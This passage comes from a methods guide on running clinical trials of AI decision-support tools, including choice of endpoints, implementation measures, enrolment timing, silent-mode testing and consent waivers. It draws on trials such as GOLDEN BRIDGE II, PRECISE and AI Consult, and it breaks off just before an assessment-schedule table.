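GOLDEN BRIDGE II, the Chinese stroke trial mentioned earlier, had a clearer target. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports that 38 hospitals used software that analysed brain images, classified the likely cause of the stroke and recommended treatment, while 39 gave usual care. All 21,603 patients had just had an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel.

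The primary endpoint was another stroke, a heart attack or death from a vascular cause within three months of the first symptoms. It occurred in 2.9% of patients in the AI hospitals and 3.9% in the others. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93), a 26% reduction in hazard. Reports of a 27% reduction refer to the 12-month result, a secondary endpoint, where the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%.

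Several features made a clinical endpoint feasible:

- **Patients at risk:** people who have just had a stroke have a fairly high risk of another. The trial recorded 736 events within three months, nearly four times as many as in Kenya.
- **Treatments that work quickly:** drugs that prevent clots can lower this risk within weeks, so better prescribing could affect the result during follow-up.
- **Events that belong together:** the same care should affect all the events in the composite. It also includes strokes caused by bleeding, which drugs against clots can make more likely, so it counts some of the harm as well as the benefit.
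- **Scale:** the hospitals enrolled patients for two and a half years. According to NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*, 21,579 of them completed the three-month follow-up.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also planned realistically, calculating in *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* that they needed 21,689 patients to detect a 26% reduction. The registry record from August 2020, copied in trials.co's *An AI-Based CDSS for Integrated Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, already lists new vascular events at three months, so the endpoint was not chosen after the fact. Under the same record, outcome assessors would not know the allocation.

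It is harder to explain how the software prevented so many events. Hospitals in the AI group delivered 91.4% of the recommended care their patients were eligible for, compared with 89.8% in the control group. With seven or eight items of care per patient, that is about one extra item for every eight patients. The AI group had about one fewer vascular event for every 95 patients, or one fewer for every 12 extra items of care. The items include swallowing tests and cholesterol drugs, and it would be remarkable if they were that effective. The software may have helped in ways the score misses, for example by matching the treatment to the cause of the stroke. Differences between the hospitals may also have contributed. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports that the investigators mention differences in care patterns and later outpatient care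 as limitations.

Disability did not differ significantly between the groups. I don't think this is anomalous, although one of the doctors who rated the paper for the American College of Physicians found it slightly so. Only about 1 patient in 100 avoided a new event, and most disability in these patients would come from the stroke that brought them to hospital.

The mortality results show why a trial should rest its conclusion on one endpoint. *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025), a NeuroNews conference report, described significantly fewer deaths from any cause within 12 months in the AI group (hazard ratio 0.77). The *BMJ* paper a year later found no significant difference in deaths. The hazard ratio for the primary endpoint changed little, from 0.71 to 0.74, but its *p*-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.01, possibly because the final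 analysis allowed more fully for differences between hospitals. The trial's main conclusion still held, but a claim that the system reduced deaths would have had to be withdrawn.

### When a process or implementation endpoint can be primary

A process endpoint can be primary if good evidence already shows that the process helps patients. The opioid trial at UPMC is a reasonable example, because naloxone reverses overdoses and a trial large enough to count overdose deaths would be very hard to run. The measure should also be hard to improve through better documentation alone, so a dispensed prescription is a better measure than a rating of the notes.

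An *implementation endpoint* measures whether and how staff delivered and used the workflow. It can be primary when the question is about delivery. If earlier trials had established that a prompt visit from the rapid-response nurse saves lives, a hospital could compare paging with phone calls by counting how many patients the nurse reached within 30 minutes. It can also be primary in a small pilot that tests whether a larger trial is practical. In both cases, investigators should record deaths and other serious harms, and limit their conclusion to what they measured.

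Process endpoints are tempting because they are more likely to give a positive result. It helps to ask the hospital beforehand whether it would keep paying for the tool if the process improved but patients did no better. If the answer is no, the trial needs a clinical endpoint.

### Handling two primary endpoints

Some investigators want to measure both patient outcomes and the care given. Ranta, Dovey and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy and safety of a TIA/stroke electronic support tool (FASTEST) trial*, planned two primary outcomes for software that helped GPs manage minor strokes: a stroke within 90 days, and whether the GP followed the national guideline. Measuring both can show where a workflow failed. In *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital*, a trial of a heart-attack risk score in 3,050 English patients, the score improved neither adherence to guidelines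 nor the rate of cardiovascular events, probably because it didn't change care enough to affect patients.

With two primary endpoints, the protocol has to say what counts as success. There are several ways to do this:

| Rule | How to test | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both must improve | Test each at the usual 5% level | Two endpoints with 80% power each give only 64% power together, if they are independent |
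| Either is enough | Test each at 2.5% | Each test needs a larger sample, and success may mean only that the process improved |
| Fixed order | Test the first at 5%, and the second only if the first succeeds | A failure on the first endpoint rules out any formal claim about the second |

The "either" rule needs the stricter significance level because two independent tests at 5% would give a useless tool almost a 10% chance of appearing to work. The rule can also change whether a trial counts as positive. If the AI Consult trial had named the quality of treatment plans as a second primary endpoint and required success on only one, the same data would have made it a positive trial.

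The order of testing also matters. In the blood-clot trial, appropriate preventive treatment had not increased, so the investigators could not have claimed the fall in clots if they had tested the process first. The case for that order is that care has to change before patients can benefit.

A single clinical primary endpoint is usually better, with a process measure as a secondary endpoint to help explain the result. The ward-alert trial uses death within 30 days as its only primary endpoint, and records how many patients the nurse reached in time so that investigators can distinguish ineffective visits from visits that never happened.

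## Measuring whether the workflow was delivered and used

Suppose the ward-alert trial ends with the same death rate on the alert and control wards. The nurse may have reached nearly every patient in time, but the visits didn't help. Or the nurse may have reached only one patient in seven, because the phones had no signal in half the building. The hospital should drop the alerts in the first case and fix the phones in the second. The trial needs implementation endpoints as well as a count of deaths to distinguish the two cases.

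*Adoption, reach, and implementation of a cancer education intervention* calls the first case intervention failure and the second implementation failure. *We start where we are* calls it a Type III error to blame the intervention for a null result caused by poor delivery.

Implementation failure and intervention failure often occur in the same trial. The 3D trial tested a new way for general practices to care for people with several long-term conditions, and found no effect on quality of life. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result* reports evidence of both failures in that trial. The evaluators doubted that the two could be separated cleanly, but still found the distinction useful for working out which faults a later attempt could fix.

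Delivery records can also rule out non-delivery as the explanation for a null result. *Exploring implementation and sustainability of a community paramedicine model to reduce hospitalizations* (Ridgeway, Lampman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial without AI in which Mayo Clinic paramedics visited patients at home. The visits didn't reduce patients' use of hospitals and emergency departments over 30 days. The paramedics had seen 115 of the 119 patients assigned to them, nearly nine times each on average, so the null result didn't come from a failure to visit. Delays may have contributed, since the first visit came an average of 3.5 days after randomisation. Patients and clinicians were very satisfied despite the null result, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of benefit.

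Studies of medical AI often don't report whether the workflow was delivered and used. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 32 reported only technical performance. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* reviewed randomised trials of software that advises on prescribing. In the five trials that gave figures, clinicians followed between 17% and 74% of the advice. Another four didn't report how much was followed. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* and concluded that the mixed results of prediction and decision-support tools depended on how well each tool fitted into the workflow. This is plausible but hard to check, because so few trials measure delivery.

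### Following an alert to the bedside

Investigators can count how many patients remain at each step between admission and a timely visit. The table shows these counts for the alert wards in the ward-alert trial, using invented figures and only the first page about each patient.

| Step | What to count | Patients | Share of the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible | Adults admitted to an alert ward | 10,000 | – |
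| Scored | Patients who received at least one score | 9,500 | 95% |
| Reached the threshold | Patients with a score of 70 or more | 1,000 | 11% |
| Alert fired | Patients about whom the software sent a page | 980 | 98% |
| Alert delivered | Patients whose page arrived on a nurse's phone | 940 | 96% |
| Seen | Patients whose page a nurse opened | 850 | 90% |
| Acted on | Patients whom the nurse then examined | 720 | 85% |
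| Acted on in time | Patients examined within 30 minutes of the page | 600 | 83% |

Each step after the threshold loses at most 17% of patients, but only 600 of the 1,000 patients who needed a visit got one in time through the alert. The table also shows where the other 400 were lost. Better phones could help at most the 40 whose pages never arrived, while 250 had a nurse who opened the page but came late or not at all.

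The comparison of deaths excludes the 500 patients without a score, because follow-up starts when a patient's score reaches 70. Investigators should still count deaths among these patients. The workflow can't help people it doesn't score, and a hospital would want to know if many of its deaths occurred among them.

Each count depends on what the software records. A typing error may distort a score. The PRECISE software now rejects missing vital signs, but Morrison and colleagues note that it would accept a physiologically impossible number. A nurse may open a page without reading it. A nurse who arrives at 14:10 but writes the note at 15:00 will appear to have arrived 50 minutes later than they did unless the form asks for the arrival time.

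The team should test the sequence before the trial starts. At Emory, Morrison and colleagues created 15 simulated patients, including some in the control group, some outside Group D and some who had passed through a general ward. The alert fired only for the two patients who were meant to trigger it.

### Turning the frameworks into counts

Implementation researchers have standard lists of what to measure. *Outcomes for implementation research* (2011), by Proctor and colleagues, proposes eight outcomes and separates them from the clinical results of treatment. The RE-AIM framework, which Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019) review in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, has five headings: reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. Effectiveness covers the effect on patients, and the other four headings overlap with Proctor's list. Hospital logs can supply most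 of the numbers.

| Proctor's outcome | Closest RE-AIM heading | Measure in the ward-alert trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration | Reach | Patients whose page reached a nurse ÷ patients whose score reached 70 |
| Adoption | Adoption | Nurses who answered at least one page this month ÷ rapid-response nurses on the rota |
| Fidelity (delivery as planned) | Implementation | Visits within 30 minutes ÷ pages sent |
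| Feasibility | Implementation | Hours in which the software produced scores ÷ hours in the trial |
| Implementation cost | Implementation | Staff time, software and training per patient |
| Sustainability | Maintenance | The fidelity measure again, six months after the trial ends |
| Acceptability and appropriateness | None | Nurses' answers to a short questionnaire |

Glasgow and colleagues report that researchers often confuse reach, which concerns patients, with adoption, which concerns staff and sites. A system could reach 90% of patients in the hospitals that use it even if only one hospital in ten has adopted it. Glasgow and colleagues don't expect every study to measure everything, but they want investigators to choose their measures in advance. The ward-alert trial's protocol could define delivery as adequate if a nurse examined at least half of the patients in time. Without a threshold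 set in advance, supporters of the alerts can explain away any null result by calling the delivery poor.

PRISM, a related framework, covers factors that might explain the counts: the patients and staff, the intervention, the organisation's resources, and outside influences such as guidelines and payment rules. For example, a log might show that nurses answered fewer pages after March, but someone would have to interview the nurses to find out that the hospital had cut the night staff.

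### Hybrid trials and the state of the evidence

A *hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial* tests whether an intervention works and measures how well staff deliver it. Curran, Landes and colleagues (2022) describe three types in *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies*.

| Type | Main question | When it suits | Example with ward alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
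| 1 | Does the intervention work? | Evidence of benefit is limited or mixed | Compare deaths with and without alerts, and record how staff respond |
| 2 | Does it work, and does a given way of delivering it work? | There is some evidence, and a delivery strategy is ready to test | Compare deaths with and without alerts, and test whether weekly feedback speeds up the nurses |
| 3 | Which way of delivering it works best? | Evidence of benefit is strong and the intervention needs little change | Compare pages with phone calls by response time, and keep recording deaths |

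Most AI-guided workflows belong in type 1, because few have been shown to improve patients' outcomes. A proven tool may also need a type 1 trial if a hospital adapts it heavily for a new population. *Methodological progress note* does cite a type 3 trial of decision-support software for chronic pain. Curran and colleagues advise against any hybrid trial when an intervention's safety is still unknown. When nobody doubts the benefit, as with a highly effective vaccine, they recommend studying delivery alone.

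Baloh, Landes and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid type 1 effectiveness-implementation studies*, point out that trials often support delivery in ways that ordinary hospitals can't afford, such as paying clinics or stepping in when staff stop following the protocol. If the ward-alert team telephones every nurse who misses a page, those calls become part of the intervention, like the encouragement in the earlier study at Penda. The team should repair a broken pager at once, but it should decide before the trial whether to follow up with nurses who respond slowly, and record each time it does. Baloh and colleagues also recommend planning the implementation measures before the trial and waiting until it ends to analyse those meant to explain its result, which protects the main comparison.

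### Measures that both groups have

Investigators can check whether staff on the alert wards followed the protocol by counting how many pages nurses answered within 30 minutes. The control wards have no pages to compare, so this count doesn't show whether patients got help sooner than they would have without the alerts.

The time from the score reaching 70 to the first assessment by a doctor or rapid-response nurse can be compared between groups, because the software also calculates the score on control wards, where it is hidden from staff. Suppose staff assess 75% of patients on the alert wards within 30 minutes. If the figure on the control wards is 45%, the alerts have made a large difference to care. If it is 70%, they have barely changed care and are unlikely to reduce deaths much.

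The denominator for the percentage assessed should include every patient whose score reached 70. A median time to assessment, calculated only among assessed patients, would leave out those who died first and those who were never assessed. Recording also has to be equally complete in both groups. Nurses on alert wards fill in a form after each visit, but a doctor on a control ward may examine a patient and write nothing for hours. The time of the next full set of vital signs or the next treatment order is a cruder measure of attention, but it is recorded in both groups.

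The same distinction applies to the two real trials. In PRECISE, only clinicians in the intervention group could dismiss an alert, but investigators can compare the amounts of balanced fluid and saline that patients received in both groups. In the AI Consult trial, Agweyu and colleagues could measure adherence to the tool's advice only among officers who had it, but they could compare prescriptions across all officers.

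Running the model silently in the control group also lets investigators compare how often clinicians in each group act in line with its recommendations. Suppose clinicians with the tool do what it recommends in 70% of cases. If control clinicians, who never see the advice, do what it would have recommended in 60%, the advice has raised agreement by only 10 percentage points.

### What the logs showed in PRECISE and AI Consult

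The PRECISE software screened 361,522 emergency department visits and found 8,395 eligible patients. About a quarter of these patients belonged to Group D and joined the trial. Clinicians dismissed roughly 362 of the 1,378 alerts, or about a quarter.

These figures count alerts, so they don't show that doctors accepted the advice for three-quarters of patients. The software could produce a new alert each time a clinician ordered saline, so one patient could account for several dismissals. The count also leaves out verbal orders, which bypass the alert. Morrison and colleagues give the example of an urgent resuscitation, where a doctor may ask for fluid aloud. If doctors gave another 500 saline orders that way, alerts that nobody dismissed would cover only 54% of all saline orders (1,016 of 1,878). The missing orders might also be for some of the sickest patients.

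An earlier version of the Emory alert fired whenever saline appeared in a standard set of orders. The team replaced it with a more limited one to avoid annoying clinicians, who might have begun to ignore so many alerts. If the replacement doesn't fire for those sets, the saline in them is also missing from the count.

In the AI Consult trial, the expert panel judged most of the officers' decisions about red alerts (716) unjustified. This may largely reflect how the panel treated partial adherence, the most common response. The panel approved of 918 of the 1,000 pieces of advice it reviewed, but officers followed only 195 in full, so in at least 723 cases an officer didn't fully follow good advice. If these are mostly the same cases as the 716, the decisions judged unjustified could include some in which the officer changed the drug as advised but skipped a recommended test. Recording which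 parts of each piece of advice the officer adopted, such as the diagnosis, the drug, the test and the referral, would be more informative.

### Why a high acceptance rate can be bad

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Clinicians at one clinic accept all 100, including the 20 bad ones. Clinicians at another clinic accept 70 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. Their acceptance rate is lower, at 72%, but they make 12 mistakes (2 bad recommendations accepted and 10 good ones rejected) instead of 20.

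Trials should therefore report acceptance of good and bad advice separately. Experts can rate a sample of the advice without knowing what the clinician did. Some dismissals in PRECISE may have been correct, since the alert allowed saline for patients with a strong clinical reason to have it. The software required clinicians to give a reason for keeping their original order, and reviewing those reasons would help to show how many dismissals were correct.

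A tool can also have a high acceptance rate because it recommends what clinicians were already going to do. For example, doctors who had already opened the order form for antibiotics would readily accept a prompt to order them.

Clinicians can also use advice without accepting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat patients in written cases, choosing for each from 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with drugs to raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every plan, and the investigators called the top-rated ones optimal. One group saw a single AI recommendation, while others saw a list of options to consider or to avoid.

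The AI was often wrong because the investigators had deliberately picked complicated cases. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal plan 31.8% of the time. The physicians who were given that recommendation actually chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, although chance could explain the difference.

These physicians chose the exact plan that the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without the advice, so a simple agreement rate would understate the AI's influence. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring plan, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice of drugs, in 38.8% of decisions, against 25.5% without AI. In these cases, neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. When the advice was good,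 the share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". A log with only two categories, followed and not followed, would record every plan that was close to the AI's but not identical as a rejection. The evidence for a benefit is still thin, because it comes from a secondary analysis of six written cases that judged plans by expert ratings rather than patients' survival. In these cases the better plans were often close to the AI's. If the advice had been badly wrong, moving partway towards it could have made care worse.

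Investigators could detect adaptation in a trial by asking clinicians to record a plan before the advice appears, then comparing that plan with the final order. Committing to a plan first may change how clinicians use the advice, so this works better in a small sample than as a routine part of the workflow.

### DRES-POCAI, where uptake is the main outcome

In some trials, the main difficulty is getting the service to patients. Diabetes can damage the retina before it causes symptoms, and treatment works best at that stage, so guidelines recommend screening every year, but many patients never get to the eye clinic. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes the DRES-POCAI trial, which takes place in two San Diego community clinics that serve patients with limited access to care. The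 investigators randomise patients either to have AI read photographs of their eyes during a clinic visit or to receive the usual referral to a specialist.

The primary endpoint is whether the patient completes screening within 90 days. This is reasonable because doctors already agree that screening is worthwhile, and an earlier trial tested the AI's accuracy. In that trial, the AI detected 96% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared 88% of people without it.

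The comparison favours the AI group, though, because its patients have the photographs taken at the visit when they enrol, so nearly all of them should complete the screening. Diaz and colleagues expect completion to rise from 59% to 69%. But the 59% is the share of all diabetes patients at the two clinics who were screened in the past year, and the trial admits only people who have gone at least 11 months without screening. Far fewer than 59% of these patients may complete a referral within 90 days.

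The completion rate also depends on whether "completed" includes patients with ungradable images. The software reports an image as ungradable after three failed attempts. Suppose staff photograph 400 of the 424 patients in the AI group and 40 of the results are ungradable. Completion is 94% with those 40 patients included and 85% without them.

Data on the later steps of the workflow will show more about whether patients benefit. The clinic processes a referral within 24 hours if the AI finds disease and within 72 hours if the image is ungradable, and the trial tracks whether patients then see the specialist. It also counts screening orders, completed screenings, failed attempts and the time each patient spends in front of the camera. Research assistants take the photographs, and both groups get health education and help with booking appointments. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary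 clinics may not provide this support and suggest a later study without it.

### Workload, cost and who gets left out

Investigators should count every page when they measure workload. If each of the 1,000 patients in the ward-alert trial triggers two pages over a year, the nurse on duty gets just under three per 12-hour shift. Even if that average is manageable, some winter nights could bring eight. The trial should therefore report the busiest shifts separately and check whether responses slow down as pages accumulate or as nurses get used to them. It should also record how long nurses take to answer other calls.

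Longer consultations also add to workload. In the AI Consult trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that the median consultation length was the same in both groups, but consultations with the tool tended to be longer, by at most about a minute. That could still add up for an officer who sees dozens of patients a day.

Running the model is often a small part of the total cost. Suppose the ward alerts lead to 1,500 extra visits of 40 minutes each. At $60 an hour, those 1,000 hours of nursing cost $60,000. Software, maintenance and training add $120,000. If the alerts prevent 12 deaths, the hospital has spent $15,000 for each death prevented. AI Consult's cost of $0.04 per patient covers only the use of the language model, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of ownership could change the conclusion that the tool saves money.

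An overall figure for reach can also hide a group that the workflow serves badly. Suppose 80% of patients on the alert wards speak English and 20% speak another language. If nurses examine 64% of the first group in time but only 44% of the second, the overall figure is 60%. If a timely visit helps everyone equally, patients in the second group get, on average, about two-thirds as much benefit as those in the first. Investigators can repeat the table of steps for each group to find the cause. Staff might chart vital signs less often for patients who speak another language, or the nurse might be waiting for an interpreter.

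Glasgow and colleagues found that studies seldom report how well the participating patients and sites represent the wider population. This matters for eye screening because some groups need it more than others. Diaz and colleagues cite rates of sight-threatening retinal disease of 8.7% among Black people with diabetes and 7.1% among Hispanic people, compared with 3.6% among white people. They also warn that smaller clinics may be unable to afford the cameras, licences and trained staff the system requires. A trial in clinics that can afford the system won't reveal this barrier, so investigators should also record which sites declined to take part and why.

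## Enrolling patients when the model fires, and scheduling assessments

In the ward-alert trial, a patient joins when their score first reaches 70. The software has to score patients on intervention and control wards with the same version, inputs and hourly timetable, and log when each patient first reaches 70. The log is needed because the control wards send no pages to nurses, so pages can't be used to time enrolment.

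In the opioid trial at UPMC, Gellad and colleagues enrol patients at the first visit where an alert appears or would have appeared, and start follow-up that day in every group. The trial enrolled 798 patients in 11 weeks, against a target of 800.

The intervention can still change who joins later. The opioid model uses prescriptions as an input, so if the nudges lead doctors to prescribe fewer opioids to everyone, the software will flag fewer of their patients in later months. Fast enrolment limits this problem, and investigators can check for it by comparing monthly enrolment between groups.

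### Starting follow-up at the same moment

Suppose the alerts have no effect, and 80 of every 1,000 patients whose score reaches 70 die within 30 days on both the alert and control wards. If the control wards had no hidden scores, an analyst might compare the alert patients with everyone admitted to the control wards. Of 10,000 people admitted there, 1,000 would have reached 70, and 80 of them would die. Another 90 might die among the remaining 9,000. The control death rate would be 1.7%, against 8% in the alert group, so alerts with no effect would appear to raise the death rate nearly fivefold.

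Even with the right control patients, counting their 30 days from admission biases the comparison. Suppose they all reach 70 five days after admission, and one of the 1,000 dies on each of the last five days of the correct follow-up period. Counting from admission misses those five deaths and instead includes five days in which nobody could have died, because a patient who dies before reaching 70 never joins the trial. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time*. The control group then has 75 deaths instead of 80, which would make a useless alert look slightly harmful.

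Starting follow-up too late on the alert wards has the opposite effect. Suppose it begins when the nurse reaches the bedside, and 10 patients die before then. The analyst would count 70 deaths among 990 patients, or 7.1%, and a useless alert would appear to cut deaths by 12%. The index time in both groups should therefore be the moment the patient's score reaches 70, however long the page or the nurse takes.

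### Repeat alerts, readmissions and late results

The protocol needs a rule for every patient who doesn't follow the simple path. The ward-alert trial could use these:

| Situation | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| The score falls below 70 and rises again | The patient stays enrolled from the first time, and later pages are part of the workflow |
| The patient goes home and is readmitted | The patient doesn't join again, but the ward treats them as it treats everyone else |
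| The patient moves to a ward in the other group | The patient counts in the group of the ward where they first reached 70, and the team records the move |
| The score is already 70 or more when the trial starts | The patient doesn't join during that stay, because the index time has passed |
| A test result arrives late | The original score stands |
| The software stops working | Nobody joins during the outage, and the first score of 70 or more afterwards counts |

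Without the readmission rule, one death could count twice. A patient might reach 70 on 1 March, go home, reach 70 again on 15 March and die on 20 March, which is within 30 days of both dates. PRECISE does let patients rejoin if they are readmitted, and avoids double counting by assigning each death to the hospital stay in which it happened. But a patient who goes home, returns a week later and dies without re-entering the trial counts only as a survivor of the first stay.

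Excluding patients who move between groups makes those moves harder to handle. Agweyu and colleagues excluded the 306 patients who saw officers from both groups, and another 254 who saw several officers from the same group. Some of these patients saw a second officer at a follow-up review. Patients whose symptoms haven't cleared up are more likely to need a review, so the exclusions may have removed some treatment failures. The 254 were split almost evenly between the groups (130 and 124), so leaving them out probably didn't distort the comparison much. Counting every patient under the first officer they saw would have made the exclusions unnecessary.

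Late results matter because the finished record contains information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a patient scores 66 at 10:00, and a blood result that arrives at 10:40 raises the score to 72 at 11:00, which is the index time. If an analyst later recalculated the scores using the time the nurse took the blood, the patient would seem to have reached 70 an hour or more earlier. Doing this only for the control wards would again start the two groups' follow-up at different moments. The software should save each live score with the inputs it used.

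### How PRECISE enrols a patient

In PRECISE, the Emory sepsis trial, the health record does all the work of enrolment:

1. A clinician orders normal saline, and the order starts the screening.
2. Rules check that the patient is at least 18, has a full set of vital signs and has had a blood culture ordered in the emergency department. Doctors order this test when they suspect an infection.
3. The software compares the patient's first vital signs with the typical values for each of the four groups.
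4. If Group D is the closest match, the software draws a random number: 1 for usual care or 2 for the alert.
5. For patients who draw a 2, the alert appears every time a clinician orders saline in the emergency department or intensive care. It stops when the patient moves to a general ward or has been in hospital for 30 days.

The third step is a distance calculation. For each vital sign, the software subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation (the typical spread between patients) and then subtracts the group's typical value on that scale. It squares the five results and adds them up. Morrison and colleagues publish the figures for Group A, which for temperature (in °F) give:

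((temperature − 99.01) ÷ 1.615 − 0.780)²

A temperature of 98.0 adds about 1.98 to a patient's distance from Group D. If the patient also has a heart rate of 80, a breathing rate of 18 and a blood pressure of 95/55, the five terms add up to about 8.6. The software calculates the distance from each of the other groups in the same way, and the patient belongs to Group D if its distance is the smallest.

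The original algorithm tracked vital signs for the first eight hours in hospital, by which time many patients would already have had most of their fluid. PRECISE therefore uses only the first readings. *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial* reports that in data from an earlier trial, the two versions agreed on the group for 80% of patients, and on Group D for 90%. The trial therefore enrols some patients whom the full algorithm would have put in a different group, but it enrols them early enough to choose which fluid they get.

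The saline order is a good trigger because the clinician places it before anyone knows the patient's group. The original protocol made every Group D patient with a blood culture eligible. Some of those patients would never be offered saline and so could never set off an alert, and including them would have diluted any effect. The investigators corrected the protocol in July 2024, the month after the trial began, to match what the software already did. The correction didn't change who joined, but comparing the protocol with the software before launch would have caught the mismatch. Another hospital copying the build should make the same comparison, because the published table of screening rules leaves out the blood-culture check.

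The patient flow shows how selective the trigger was:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department visits screened | 361,522 | – |
| Eligible patients | 8,395 | 2.3% |
| Patients in Group D, all randomised | 2,012 | 24% |
| Usual care | 982 | 49% |
| Alert | 1,030 | 51% |

The software randomised each patient separately, without blocks. A difference of 48 or more between the group sizes would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it isn't evidence of a fault. Repeat alerts about the same patient didn't count as new enrolments.

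### Checking the system before anyone sees it

For its silent-mode check, the Emory team picked 25 cases at random, with at least five from each of the four groups. They calculated each patient's group outside the health record and compared the answers, and so found the four cases with zeros in place of missing vital signs.

This fault could easily have brought the wrong people into the trial. Low blood pressure distinguishes Group D, and a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) of zero is five standard deviations below the average. After the repair, the software classified another 25 patients correctly.

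Twenty-five correct cases don't rule out a substantial error rate, because software that misclassified 11% of patients would still get 25 in a row right about one time in 20. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with about 95% confidence would take about 300 correct cases. A short program can repeat the arithmetic for every patient during the silent period, so there is little reason to stop at 25. The sample should also include patients with missing readings, to confirm that the repair works.

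The 15 simulated patients tested the alert. Five were in Group D and assigned to the alert, five were in Group D and assigned to usual care, and five were outside Group D. Each set of five followed the same five paths through the hospital, three of which should switch the alert off: moving on to a ward, reaching intensive care by way of a ward, and staying more than 30 days. The alert worked correctly in all 15 cases. Adding a 17-year-old, a patient with no blood culture and a readmission would also test enrolment, where mistakes are harder to fix later than a missing alert.

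Silent mode can also show whether the workload is manageable. At UPMC, the opioid alerts ran unseen in every practice for four months while the team counted how often they fired and checked that the outcome data were arriving. Two practices then used the live alerts for another four months. For the ward-alert trial, a silent month would show how many pages each nurse can expect and how many patients will enrol.

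Even a well-tested system may have to be paused. A fluid shortage paused PRECISE from October 2024 to March 2025, when a hospital might have been unable to supply the fluid that the alert recommended. During a pause, enrolment should stop in both groups at the same time, while follow-up continues for patients who have already joined. If only the alerts stopped, patients would keep joining an "alert" group that received usual care.

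### Consent, and when a trial can do without it

In Kenya, patients and clinical officers gave written consent. A guardian consented for children, and those aged 12 or over also gave their own agreement. In PRECISE, the university's ethics board waived consent.

The difference partly reflects the setting. Patients in a clinic's waiting room have time to read a form, and the Kenyan team needed their agreement to telephone them later. An emergency doctor may want to start fluid within minutes. Asking for consent when saline was ordered would also have interfered with PRECISE's control group. Clinicians there don't know which group the algorithm has put a patient in, and the request would have revealed it.

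Consent also changed who took part in the Kenyan trial. Few eligible patients declined, but the trial excluded anyone whose mental state prevented them from consenting, who couldn't or wouldn't take follow-up calls, or who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. These patients may be more likely to do badly, so excluding them may partly explain why treatment failure was rare. The investigators also excluded 570 patients who had agreed to take part but saw an officer who hadn't.

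In the United States, the main rules on consent are in the Common Rule, which covers research supported by federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lets an ethics board waive consent if it finds and documents that:

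- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the team couldn't practicably do the research without the waiver
- the team couldn't practicably use data without identifying details, if the study uses identifiable data
- the waiver won't harm patients' rights or welfare
- patients will receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

Since January 2024, the FDA has applied the same five conditions to the trials it regulates, which can include trials of software that counts as a medical device (*Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent for Minimal Risk*, 2023). Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination.

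The PRECISE investigators gave three reasons for calling their risk minimal: both fluids are routine treatment, patients receive them only when a clinician has decided to give fluid, and the clinician makes the final choice. The board has to judge the risk that the research adds, not the danger of sepsis. Without the trial, these patients would have received one of the same two fluids, and nobody yet knows whether following the alert is better. The added risk can therefore be minimal even though the trial was designed to detect a difference as large as a halving of deaths.

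*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* makes much the same case for another sepsis trial, explaining that doctors often start drugs within minutes to raise blood pressure and that both strategies in the trial fall within usual care. The investigators still gave information about the study to all patients in the hospitals' intensive care units. The ward-alert trial could do the same with leaflets and posters on every ward.

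The FDA won't allow a consent waiver if the team could practicably do the study with consenting patients alone. A board can, however, grant one when some patients could consent but not enough to complete the trial as designed. The agency also says that a study generally can't qualify if it uses an invasive procedure for research purposes. If investigators later add something riskier, the waiver no longer applies. And if a patient has refused a request for broad consent to future research on their identifiable data, the board can't waive consent for that use.

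The case for a waiver is weaker when a language model gives open-ended advice. In the AI Consult trial, the expert panel judged some of the red-alert advice unsafe, and an ethics board might reasonably decide that such advice posed more than minimal risk even though officers could ignore it. The FDA has a separate consent exception for trials that carry more than minimal risk in life-threatening emergencies. It requires, among other things, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, that patients might benefit directly, and that there is no time to get consent from the patient or a representative.

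The board should also decide whether staff are research participants. The ward-alert trial measures how quickly named nurses respond, and the results could affect how managers treat them. If the nurses don't give individual consent, the protocol should at least prevent the hospital from using the data to discipline them.

### Building the schedule of assessments

The schedule diagram in SPIRIT 2025 should run from the first eligibility check to the end of the trial and show what happens at each point, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. To build one, investigators put the time points across the top and the activities down the side, then mark where they meet. For the ward-alert trial, the result could look like this:

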